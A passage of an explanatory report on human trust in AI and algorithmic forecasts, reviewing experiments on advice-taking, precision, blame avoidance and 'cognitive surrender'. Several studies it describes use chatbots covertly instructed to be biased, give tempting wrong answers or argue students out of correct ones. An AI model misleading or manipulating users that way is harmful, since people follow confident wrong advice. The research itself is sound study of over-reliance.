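The studies also measured different things. In the 2015 studies people had to choose one forecast or the other, while most of the 2019 experiments measured how far people moved towards the advice. Suppose someone first guesses that the man in the photograph weighs 183 pounds, and an algorithm suggests 163. If they give the advice a weight of 0.45, they change their answer to 174. If the same advice had come from other people, they would have moved only to 177. This person shows algorithm appreciation, but in both cases they give their own guess more weight than the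 advice. If they had to choose one of the two numbers, they might well keep their own, and an experimenter who recorded only that choice would count them as rejecting the algorithm.

People sometimes choose a model's forecasts over their own, as did the 66% who bet on the airline model. But those participants chose before making any forecasts, so they did not have to abandon an estimate they had already made.

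If people lean towards models until they see them fail, deference may be greatest where a forecast is hardest to check. Someone who reads a rain forecast finds out the next day whether it was right. A forecast about the economy in 2040 can't be checked yet, and Logg and colleagues note that the same is true of many financial, climate and political forecasts. A person who has never seen a model make a mistake can't easily tell whether its forecasts have all been right or have not yet been tested.

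### A trial with good and bad AI assistants

Participants in these experiments could not question the source of the advice. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) gave people a chatbot to consult while they forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The analysis covers 991 people recruited online.

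The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest language models. One of these was told to reason like a superforecaster, and the other was told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, which are how often similar things have happened before. The third assistant, the control, ran on an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts. Participants had to send at least one message, and could then use the assistant as much or as little as they liked.

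Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants helped. Average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% lower with the biased one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is odd, because the biased assistant was a much worse forecaster. When the researchers asked each assistant the questions directly, the biased one was less accurate on all six. It overestimated the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea that December by 471%, while the good assistant overestimated it by 20%.

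A question about Bitcoin explains much of the oddity. Participants had to forecast the network's hash rate, a measure of the computing power that runs the currency. Many seem to have confused this with the dollar price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. Users of the biased assistant were at most half as likely to give an answer that looked like the price. Their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher, and it was closer to the truth simply because it was higher. The researchers are unsure why the assistants differed.

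Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, and the gap between them became statistically significant. Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question after seeing the data, so this ranking needs to be confirmed in a new trial. The biased assistant outperformed the control with or without the question.

The trial cannot show how far people deferred to the assistant, because nobody gave a forecast before consulting it and so weight on advice cannot be calculated. It therefore does not establish that even bad advice is worth following. Several results suggest that many people did not simply copy. The biased assistant's direct forecast for the number of flights was 46% too high and the good assistant's was within 4%, yet the people using the biased assistant came closer to the truth. On the Bitcoin question, the good assistant's direct forecast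 was about half the true value. Most of its users gave answers far lower still, so they presumably never asked for a figure or did not adopt the one they got.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with the assistant made people think harder. Another possibility is that most people have so little idea how many flights there are in a day that any figure of roughly the right size keeps them from guessing wildly. A forecast that is 46% too high is still much better than a guess that is ten times too high. If this explanation is right, a biased forecast can help people who know almost nothing about a question, but it might mislead someone who already has a reasonable estimate.

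If that were the main reason, weaker forecasters should have gained more than stronger ones, but the researchers found no such difference. They measured skill with only three short probability questions and guesses about how others would answer them, so they could have missed a real difference. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant could make people less accurate than they would be alone, though they think this unlikely.

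### Did the assistants make forecasts more alike?

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether sharing an assistant gave people correlated errors, which would make their combined forecast less accurate. They compared the error of each group's median forecast and found no consistent harm:

| Error of the group's median forecast (lower is better) | Good assistant | Biased assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
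| All six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The planned analysis of all six questions does not support the worry about crowds. The results for the five questions in the second row are less reassuring, because the median forecast of people with the biased assistant was less accurate than the control group's, even though they were more accurate individually.

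Shared errors would produce this pattern. Wild guesses that are too high and too low largely cancel out in a median, but errors in the same direction do not, and the biased assistant's direct forecasts were too high on every question. Five questions are too few to establish this explanation, and the good assistant's group shows no sign of it. But the trial can't rule out that an assistant that helps each user could make the crowd's forecast worse.

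### Workplace AI, personal AI and human experts

A more recent experiment compared AI advice with advice from a human expert. In some rounds of the city-manager game, which Liu and Sinchaisri ran as part of a university course, participants saw advice from only one source. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave each source in two ways:

| Source of advice | Fitted weight (95% confidence interval) | Average of individual weights |
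|---|---|---|
| Workplace AI | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) | 0.44 |

The fitted weight is the single number that best reproduces everyone's final forecasts. It is highest for workplace AI, with personal AI and the human expert tied. The averages of individual weights reverse the order, with the human expert highest.

The two methods disagree because the fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first estimate. Suppose one person starts 10 units from the advice and moves 2, a weight of 0.2, while another starts 100 units away and moves 70, a weight of 0.7. The average is 0.45. The fitted weight multiplies each gap by the movement, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared gaps:

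(10 × 2 + 100 × 70) ÷ (10² + 100²) = 7,020 ÷ 10,100 ≈ 0.70

All three fitted weights in the experiment are higher than the averages, which suggests that people moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when it was further from their own estimate.

The confidence intervals overlap so much that the experiment provides little evidence that people prefer one source over another. Everyone also saw workplace AI first, then personal AI and then the human expert, with different tasks each time, so the order or the tasks could have caused the differences. When both AI sources appeared together, the fitted weights were 0.37 for workplace AI and 0.28 for personal AI, with the rest on the person's own first forecast.

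This was in one respect a harder test for AI than the 2019 experiments, which mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary participants rather than an expert. Participants also learned the true outcome after each of these rounds, so they could see how far off the advice was, and they kept using it. There was no comparison group without feedback, so we can't tell whether feedback reduced their use of the advice.

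### What larger reviews find

The meta-analysis *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 136 studies, with about 119,000 participants in total. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human doing the same job, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging the human would be more favourable than one judging the AI about 54% of the time. Li and colleagues describe this reluctance as small and decreasing.

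Results vary widely between studies around this average. In a quarter of the results people preferred the human by more than 0.42 standard deviations, and in another quarter they preferred the AI by more than 0.26. Some of this variation depends on what the AI does. People were about a third of a standard deviation less willing to accept an AI that carries out a decision than one that only gives advice, so someone who is happy to read a model's forecast may still object to a rule that acts on it automatically. Just over half of the results concern AI that acts, and a rough calculation from this puts the average response to AI that only advises close to zero.

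People were also more favourable towards the AI when they believed it was more capable than humans at the task, but the reliability of its results made no detectable difference. This is worrying because a reputation for ability can outlast the evidence for it. However, only 21 of the 287 results came from cases where people believed the AI was more capable.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI advice just as highly when they only had to evaluate it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found similar reluctance in attitudes and behaviour. The two comparisons differ, because a person facing a decision in an experiment may still only report an attitude. Even so, questionnaires about AI advice may be a poor guide to what people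 do with it.

A third meta-analysis, covering 163 studies and 93 kinds of decision, offers an explanation for when people lean each way. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people preferred AI only if it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. MIT Sloan's example of a task where people favour AI is predicting future sales. The researchers had coders rate each task on both points, so the ratings may not match what the original participants believed.

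If the explanation is right, people will tend to favour a model they think is capable for most of the forecasts discussed so far, such as those about weather and interest rates. Forecasts about individuals are different. MIT reports more resistance to AI in medical diagnosis and job interviews, where people feel a human is better able to see what is unusual about them. A manager might therefore accept a model's sales forecast and reject an equally accurate forecast of their own recovery from surgery.

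## Why does a model's forecast seem authoritative?

In the 2019 label experiments, people gave advice more weight because they believed an algorithm had produced it, even though they had no track record to judge it by. Researchers have proposed several causes for this effect. Some would be good reasons to trust a forecast, but others would make a made-up forecast seem just as authoritative.

### Hard tasks

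People are less sure of their own answers when a task is hard, so they have more reason to use anyone else's. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested whether difficulty makes people rely more on algorithms in particular. In three online experiments with about 1,500 people, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw some advice and guessed again. The advice supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. Each participant saw five hard pictures and five easy ones, which were enlarged quarters of the hard ones. In the first two experiments the advice was always the true number, so only its stated source differed.

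In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight people gave to advice by about 0.11 on easy pictures and 0.14 on hard ones. In the second, the label made a clear difference only on hard pictures. In all three experiments, the label's effect was between 0.035 and 0.038 larger on hard pictures than on easy ones.

This effect is consistent but small. If someone first guesses 1,000 people and the advice is 2,000, an extra weight of 0.04 moves their final answer by 40. Difficulty had a much larger effect on advice-taking in general, raising the weight people gave to the crowd's advice by about 0.13 in the first experiment. Most of the extra deference on hard pictures was therefore a sensible response to being unsure and had little to do with algorithms.

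The remaining difference could arise because people expect hard pictures to be difficult for a crowd but not for a machine. But the hard pictures also contained far more people, so participants may have just thought that computers are good at counting large numbers. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that such a tedious task may be a special case, and that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect. The result also may not apply to chatbots. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes research in which people assumed that the same things are difficult for language models as for humans, which would give them less reason to rely on a chatbot when a question gets harder.

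In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the reduction was slightly larger when the advice came from the algorithm than when it came from the crowd. However, the published coefficients imply that on hard pictures, people gave the doubled number about as much weight as the correct one. This makes sense, because someone who can't tell whether a picture shows 1,000 or 2,000 people can't tell which advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis similarly report in their review that people without expertise tend to rely too heavily on AI, especially as tasks become more complex.

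### The assumption that machines are objective

People may take a model's forecast as a neutral reading of the data if they assume that the model has no favourite candidate and no reputation to protect, whereas a human forecaster may have either. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) links this belief to algorithm appreciation. People tend to prefer algorithms for analytical and predictive tasks, where they see machines as more objective or consistent, but accept them less readily in healthcare, criminal justice and moral decisions. Similarly, according to UVA Darden, Luca Cian and Chiara Longoni found that customers tend to trust AI recommendations for practical products but resist them when choosing something for pleasure.

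People's belief that machines are better at calculation and prediction could also explain these differences between tasks. Perceived ability was one of the two conditions for preferring AI in the meta-analysis of 163 studies described earlier, and the tasks where machines seem objective are mostly ones where they also seem capable. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) provides more direct evidence about objectivity, since survey respondents said that the objective tone of AI answers increased their trust. But people don't always know why they trust something, and respondents also said they trusted AI less because it lacked empathy and accountability.

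The assumption is only partly right. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, while a tired forecaster may not. But a model can be consistently wrong, like the three language models in Spiro's study that all overestimated the chance of a "yes". It can also sound neutral while repeating a bias from its training data.

### Exact numbers and fluent explanations

When a person gives an exact number, it is often a sign of knowledge. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that people were more confident in them. Listeners seem to have noticed this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes research in which volunteers clearly preferred advisers who gave more precise answers.

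A computer can print a forecast to any number of decimal places, so extra digits don't necessarily mean the forecast is more accurate. Preseen's system gave an 8.8% chance that colds would halve by 2040, and FutureSearch's gave 7%, but the decimal place was no evidence that Preseen's forecast was better.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, found that a precise price influenced people's estimates more than a round one when it came from a retailer, but not when a computer program had supposedly calculated it. They told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive, either $30 or $29.75, and asked what the shop had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed a cost $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When the program had supposedly averaged the price across several shops, the gaps were $7.60 for the round price and $8.10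 for the precise one, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and Schwarz argue that listeners expect a person to be exact only for a reason, and don't expect this of a program.

However, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, found across five studies that consumers responded more favourably to information from AI when it was precise. The two results may be compatible. The 2013 program only averaged prices, and people are used to seeing decimals in an average. They may assume that something called "AI" uses more judgement, and so treat its decimals more like a person's. If so, the effect could be stronger for a chatbot that answers in conversation, but neither paper tested this.

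Other research suggests that precision does not reliably increase trust. In *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people trusted written forecasts most when they were concrete, but precision had no significant effect on trust in spoken forecasts or charts. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers used a forecasting tool in their own work. Finer-grained estimates did not increase their trust, although the researchers had expected them to.

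Whether a forecaster seems more credible using a number or a word can depend on the outcome. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked people to imagine a financial adviser who said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise or had "about a 20% chance" of rising. People found the adviser more credible for using the number if the stock then rose, but more credible for using the word if it fell. Collins and Mandel attribute this to "unlikely" sounding like advice not to buy, which gives the adviser more of the credit or blame. The choice made no difference when the forecast was "likely" or 70%.

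Fluent explanations can also raise people's confidence without good reason. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even though the extra length did not improve accuracy. A human expert usually needs some knowledge to write a long explanation, but a language model can write one for almost any conclusion. FutureSearch's 7% forecast, for example, came with four orderly reasons, the first of which began "The biology is brutal". A forecast of 17% could probably have come with equally fluent reasons.

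Explanations give a careful reader something to check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) says that conversation could likewise improve people's trust by revealing how competent an assistant is, but could also distort it through rhetoric and appeals to authority.

### Forecasts that seem personal

A forecast that seems specific to one person counters the objection that AI can't see what is unusual about people, even if it isn't based on any personal information.

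In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, a study at MIT, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people personal predictions about their future investing. Participants entered the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. The researchers told them that the predictions would come from astrology, from personality psychology and from an AI model that had analysed their play.

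In fact, none of the predictions used the participants' answers. The researchers wrote the first versions, used ChatGPT-4 to generate variations, and showed these at random. Half of the participants read that they invested rationally and would earn above-average returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would earn below-average ones. The core text was the same for all three sources, and only the framing differed. The astrology version opened with the Moon approaching Saturn, and the AI version with the "digital echo of your actions".

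In a study by Lee and colleagues, people who found an astrology prediction believable also tended to believe an AI prediction, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, attitudes to AI and other traits. People with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI prediction as more valid. A more analytical style of thinking made no significant difference. The researchers call this "rational superstition" and suggest that it comes partly from the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of oneself.

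The correlation is weaker evidence of superstition than it seems. Someone who really invests calmly would find the same sentence accurate all three times, whatever its supposed source. Some people also give high ratings to everything, which would make their belief in AI predictions correlate with their answers on the paranormal questionnaire. Lee and colleagues mention this kind of bias as a limitation.

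Comparing the labels avoids most of these problems because each participant rated all three sources. On a seven-point scale, people rated the astrology predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones, and the personality predictions about the same as the AI ones. The AI label therefore gave a prediction no more authority than the label of a short personality test did. Flattery mattered more than either label, since people who received the negative prediction rated it 1.19 points less valid than those who received the positive one.

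### Protection from blame

The causes described so far make a forecast more believable. People may also follow a system they don't particularly believe, because following it protects them from blame if things go wrong.

Albright (2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) studied Kentucky judges who decided whether defendants had to pay money bail to get out of jail before trial. The judges already received a prediction of whether each defendant had a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested. The prediction came from a checklist of twelve questions worth up to 24 points (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so if judges used the system only for information about defendants, the recommendation should not have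 changed their decisions.

Instead, judges became much more lenient. Albright compared cases just below the high-risk threshold with cases just above it, before and after the law. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so Albright adjusted for judges who had previously ignored them and found that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could already see everything the risk level showed about them.

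Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a person held in jail would have behaved well. After the law took effect, part of the blame for a bad release could fall on the legislature. This explanation fits the results, but Albright inferred the motive from the judges' decisions. Judges may also have felt that they ought to follow the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept a suggested answer.

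The case also shows that a forecast alone may give little protection from blame. The judges had the risk levels before 2011, but only about a third of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. This changed when someone with authority used the forecast to recommend an action. Similarly, a model that gives a 70% chance of flooding would give a flood officer little protection, but a council guideline that recommends closing the road at 60% would give much more.

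Doctors have some reason to think that agreeing with AI is legally safer. Experiments in the US suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice than for following it. In one experiment, described by Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that many people expect the opposite, that fear of lawsuits will stop doctors from following AI.

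Jurors may have a fair reason to blame a radiologist who dismissed a problem the AI spotted, since the radiologist had a warning and ignored it. But the protection a radiologist gets from agreeing with the AI doesn't depend on jurors believing that the AI is reliable. In one case in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the radiologist and the AI both missed a brain bleed, and half of the mock jurors sided with the patient. When jurors also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, only a third did.

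### Alexander's case for machine authority

Scott Alexander combines several of these ideas on Astral Codex Ten, where he predicts that people will accept forecasts from AI that they would reject from a person. He gives three reasons.

One reason is that precise forecasts fit people's image of machines. If a pundit gives Smith an 11% chance of winning an election, people object that nobody can know that. Alexander thinks that if an AI gives the same figure, "people will eat it up", because science fiction has taught them to imagine AI thinking that way. They may also be less inclined to suspect it of bias against Smith. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, describes the same objection to human forecasters, imagining the reply "Sure, Nostradamus" to someone who puts the chance of a famine at 12%. The 2013 price experiment only partly supports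 this explanation. Exact figures from a program neither put people off nor impressed them, whereas precision made the human more influential.

Alexander's next reason is that an AI is a standard product with a name. Many people trust the election forecaster Nate Silver, but he can't answer everyone's questions, and anyone who cites superforecasters has to explain who they are. If a particular AI earned a reputation like Silver's, anyone could consult it and cite it. That reputation would be useful if it were based on scored forecasts, but people may assume that a reputation for one ability applies to others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. People could therefore trust a chatbot's forecasts because it is known for writing good code, even if it has no record of accurate forecasting.

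Alexander's last reason is that an AI has nothing to gain by misleading the user, whereas traders in a prediction market may exploit a badly worded question to make money. But the company behind an AI can have interests of its own. Preseen sells forecasts and has also reported large profits from betting on the prediction market Kalshi. Its customers therefore can't assume it has no stake in the events it predicts, though this isn't evidence that its forecasts are slanted. Alexander also worries that companies or governments might bias the forecasts of future systems.

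He also gives evidence against his own prediction. He writes that every day he sees intelligent people on Twitter post opinions that a quick check with an AI would show to be false, and that some of them are building or investing in those same AIs. He is therefore pessimistic that better forecasts will change many minds. His own refusal to accept the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for an AI treaty also suggests that they may not.

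These are anecdotes, and most of the people on Twitter hadn't asked an AI, which is different from rejecting its answer. But the MIT experiment supports his pessimism. Participants who received a negative prediction found it less believable, and the drop was about as large for AI as for astrology. Alexander's reasons probably apply best to questions on which people have no strong opinion. He hopes that a long run of accurate forecasts would gradually make people more willing to listen on questions where they do.

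### Which causes track accuracy?

If a forecasting model became much less accurate overnight but kept the same name, style and number of decimal places in its answers, only some of the causes above would soon weaken.

Trust based on experience would weaken if users learned that the forecasts were wrong. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes experiments in which people made many decisions and chose when to use an algorithm's advice. They weighed their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall performance, and did about as well as the best possible strategy. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review, reports that credibility based on experience seems to influence people's acceptance of forecasts more than presumed credibility. A brand would also lose its authority, but only if people based its reputation on its forecasts and kept checking them.

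A person who finds a question hard has good reason to think their own estimate is poor, but can't infer from that how good the model's estimate is. On a question that is hard for everyone, like the treaty, a person may feel a strong need for help that the model can't provide.

Exact figures, fluent explanations, a personal tone and the belief that machines are objective would all make a model's forecasts seem just as authoritative if they became less accurate. So would the protection from blame that comes with following the model, at least until the people who assign blame noticed the change. None of this does harm while the forecasts are good, since someone who trusts an accurate forecast because of its decimal places still has an accurate forecast. Trust becomes misplaced when accuracy falls but these cues remain. The risk is greatest for long-range forecasts, because users have little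 else to judge them by.

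## What happens to people's judgement when the model is wrong?

When a model gives wrong advice, many people follow it, including some who would have found the right answer alone. They can also end up more confident than people who worked without help, and much less willing to say "I don't know". Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice.

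Researchers plant errors in a model's advice because over-reliance is hard to detect when the advice is right. Someone who follows correct advice may have checked it or just copied it, and copying would have been sensible anyway. The difference appears only when the model is wrong, which a good model seldom is. If 100 people each put ten questions to a model that is right 95% of the time, researchers get about 50 errors to study, probably on the hardest questions. By planting errors, they can get as many as they need and compare right and wrong advice on the same questions.

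Researchers can plant an error only if they already know the right answer, so these experiments use puzzles, trivia and pictures instead of forecasts. Mistakes in a real forecast are probably harder to spot, because nobody knows the answer yet.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a particular mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

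In the first of three experiments, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a university laboratory. 238 of them could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which was built into the survey, and the other 121 had no AI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Overall, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

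The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chatbot, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was available. The wrong advice was also the answer many people reach on their own, so some of those who gave it would have made the same mistake without AI. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm from wrong advice.

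Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses AI as a tool but keeps thinking. They count every adopted wrong answer as surrender. Across the three experiments, people adopted the wrong answer in 73% of the cases in which they opened the chatbot and it was set to be wrong. That count would include a person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, so the experiments don't show how much people thought before adopting a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often. Some of the high scorers may have been better at checking the advice, while others may have known how to solve the puzzle themselves.

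### Faces and drone targets

A study at Lancaster University seems more reassuring. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or AI-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for others. The guidance was right for exactly half the faces. Participants were 66% accurate, compared with 67% in an earlier study without guidance. The supposed source made no significant difference.

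Pearson and colleagues found that people in the AI group agreed with right guidance on 30.5 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40. They conclude from this difference that people used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored the guidance would also agree with it more often when it was right. Someone who can classify 67% of faces correctly without guidance would agree with right guidance on about 27 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on about 13.

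Compared with those figures, both kinds of guidance influenced people, by about four or five faces each. Accuracy in the AI group was about 76% with right guidance and 55% with wrong guidance, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Wrong guidance lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points from the 67% baseline, close to the 14-point drop in the puzzle experiment. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from different people. Within the AI group, participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones, although attitudes might not be the cause.

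Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone attack in two earlier experiments, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

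When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54%. The 423 participants in the second experiment changed their answer 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they never found out whether it had been right.

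Some switching was reasonable given what participants knew. If two equally accurate observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right, so neither has a reason to prefer their own answer. People who switched most of the time presumably thought the robot was better at the task, and participants in the second experiment rated it as more capable than themselves. They were wrong to assume it had any ability at all. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so the results do not show that people defer more to a robot than to a person.

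They also point out that the task does not resemble real military procedures. People may be more sceptical when the advice is about ethics. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants who opened the chatbot followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%).

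The time limit reduced accuracy, and good advice made up for much of the loss. On a puzzle that everyone had to solve without AI, 33% of people with the time limit were right, compared with 47% of people without it. Under the same limit, people who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right, but only 12% when it was set to be wrong. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

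The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who received neither payment nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of the chatbot.

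| Percentage of puzzles solved | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Money and feedback clearly reduced the number of wrong answers. But they improved people's unaided answers even more, so people given wrong advice still did worse than they could have done alone. The gap between the first and last rows is about 12 points without money and feedback and 19 points with them. Each person solved only one puzzle without AI, so the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the gap shrank.

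This experiment cannot separate the effects of money and feedback, because the same people received both. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes experiments that tested feedback separately. In one, students discussed five science and logic questions with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. It was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and had typically been very sure of.

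| Students who gave up their right answer | After four wrong answers from the chatbot | After four right answers from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 48% | 38% |
| Feedback after each question | 21% | 67% |

When students got no feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. Four wrong answers in a row did not put them off, presumably because they didn't realise the answers were wrong. Feedback protected students from the bad chatbot, but those who had learned that their chatbot was reliable were the easiest to mislead when it finally argued for a wrong answer. Their trust was reasonable, given its record. A forecaster with a long run of successes could mislead people in the same way.

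Students who saw only a one-line recommendation gave up their answer less often than those who talked with the chatbot (17% against 42%, averaged over the other conditions). This may partly explain why the short guidance in the face study had a limited effect. The chatbot was also trying to persuade students, unlike an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake, so the figures for conversations may be unusually high.

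Feedback in these experiments was immediate and unambiguous, unlike feedback on long-range forecasts.

### From planted errors to actual harm

Experiments with planted errors show what people do when a model is wrong, but not how often they are harmed, because the researchers decide how often the model is wrong. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw called the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" but said they do not fully map how people use AI in everyday life. He added that cognitive surrender can improve both accuracy and speed.

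The results of the first puzzle experiment support him. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. If people use it in the same way whatever the value of p, the percentage of puzzles they solve will be

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

With p = 0.5, roughly as in the experiment, the expression gives 51%, compared with the 46% that people solved without AI. So even a chatbot that was wrong half the time seems to have helped slightly on average. The expression equals 45.8, the unrounded figure for people without AI, when p = 0.36, so a chatbot that was right on more than 36% of the puzzles would have been better than none. One that was right on 95% would have raised people's score to 69%.

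The break-even point is so low because people did badly on their own. In the third experiment, people who received money and feedback solved 64% of the puzzles without AI, and the same calculation gives a break-even point of 53%. The better someone's own judgement is, the more accurate a model has to be before access to it helps them.

These calculations assume that people would use the chatbot the same way as it became more reliable. The experiment with students suggests that people might follow it more, which would increase both the gain from its right answers and the loss from its wrong ones. The calculations also treat every mistake as equally serious. If a flood model is right on 95 ordinary days and wrong on the five days when the river floods, an officer who always follows it will be right 95% of the time but miss every flood.

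### Confidence that people have not earned

Besides adopting wrong answers, people may become more certain of them. In the first puzzle experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles and those without it solved about 46%. But if we read the ratings as the percentage of answers people thought were right, those without the chatbot overestimated themselves by about 19 points and those with it by about 26. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

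Working with a confident AI may have a lasting effect on people's confidence in their own judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which this confidence rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped using it, and feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

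Agreement can raise confidence too. When the drone robot agreed with people and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right.

However, people do not always become more confident when they follow advice. In the first drone experiment, those who switched to the robot's answer were about 49% confident before they switched and 48% afterwards. In the face study, more confident answers were still more likely to be right, whether the guidance supposedly came from an AI or from humans. The puzzle chatbot gave a reason for each answer, which may explain why it increased confidence more, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

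### The loss of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that mainly tested whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure in their puzzle experiments. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say that they didn't know or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and its answers were almost always wrong.

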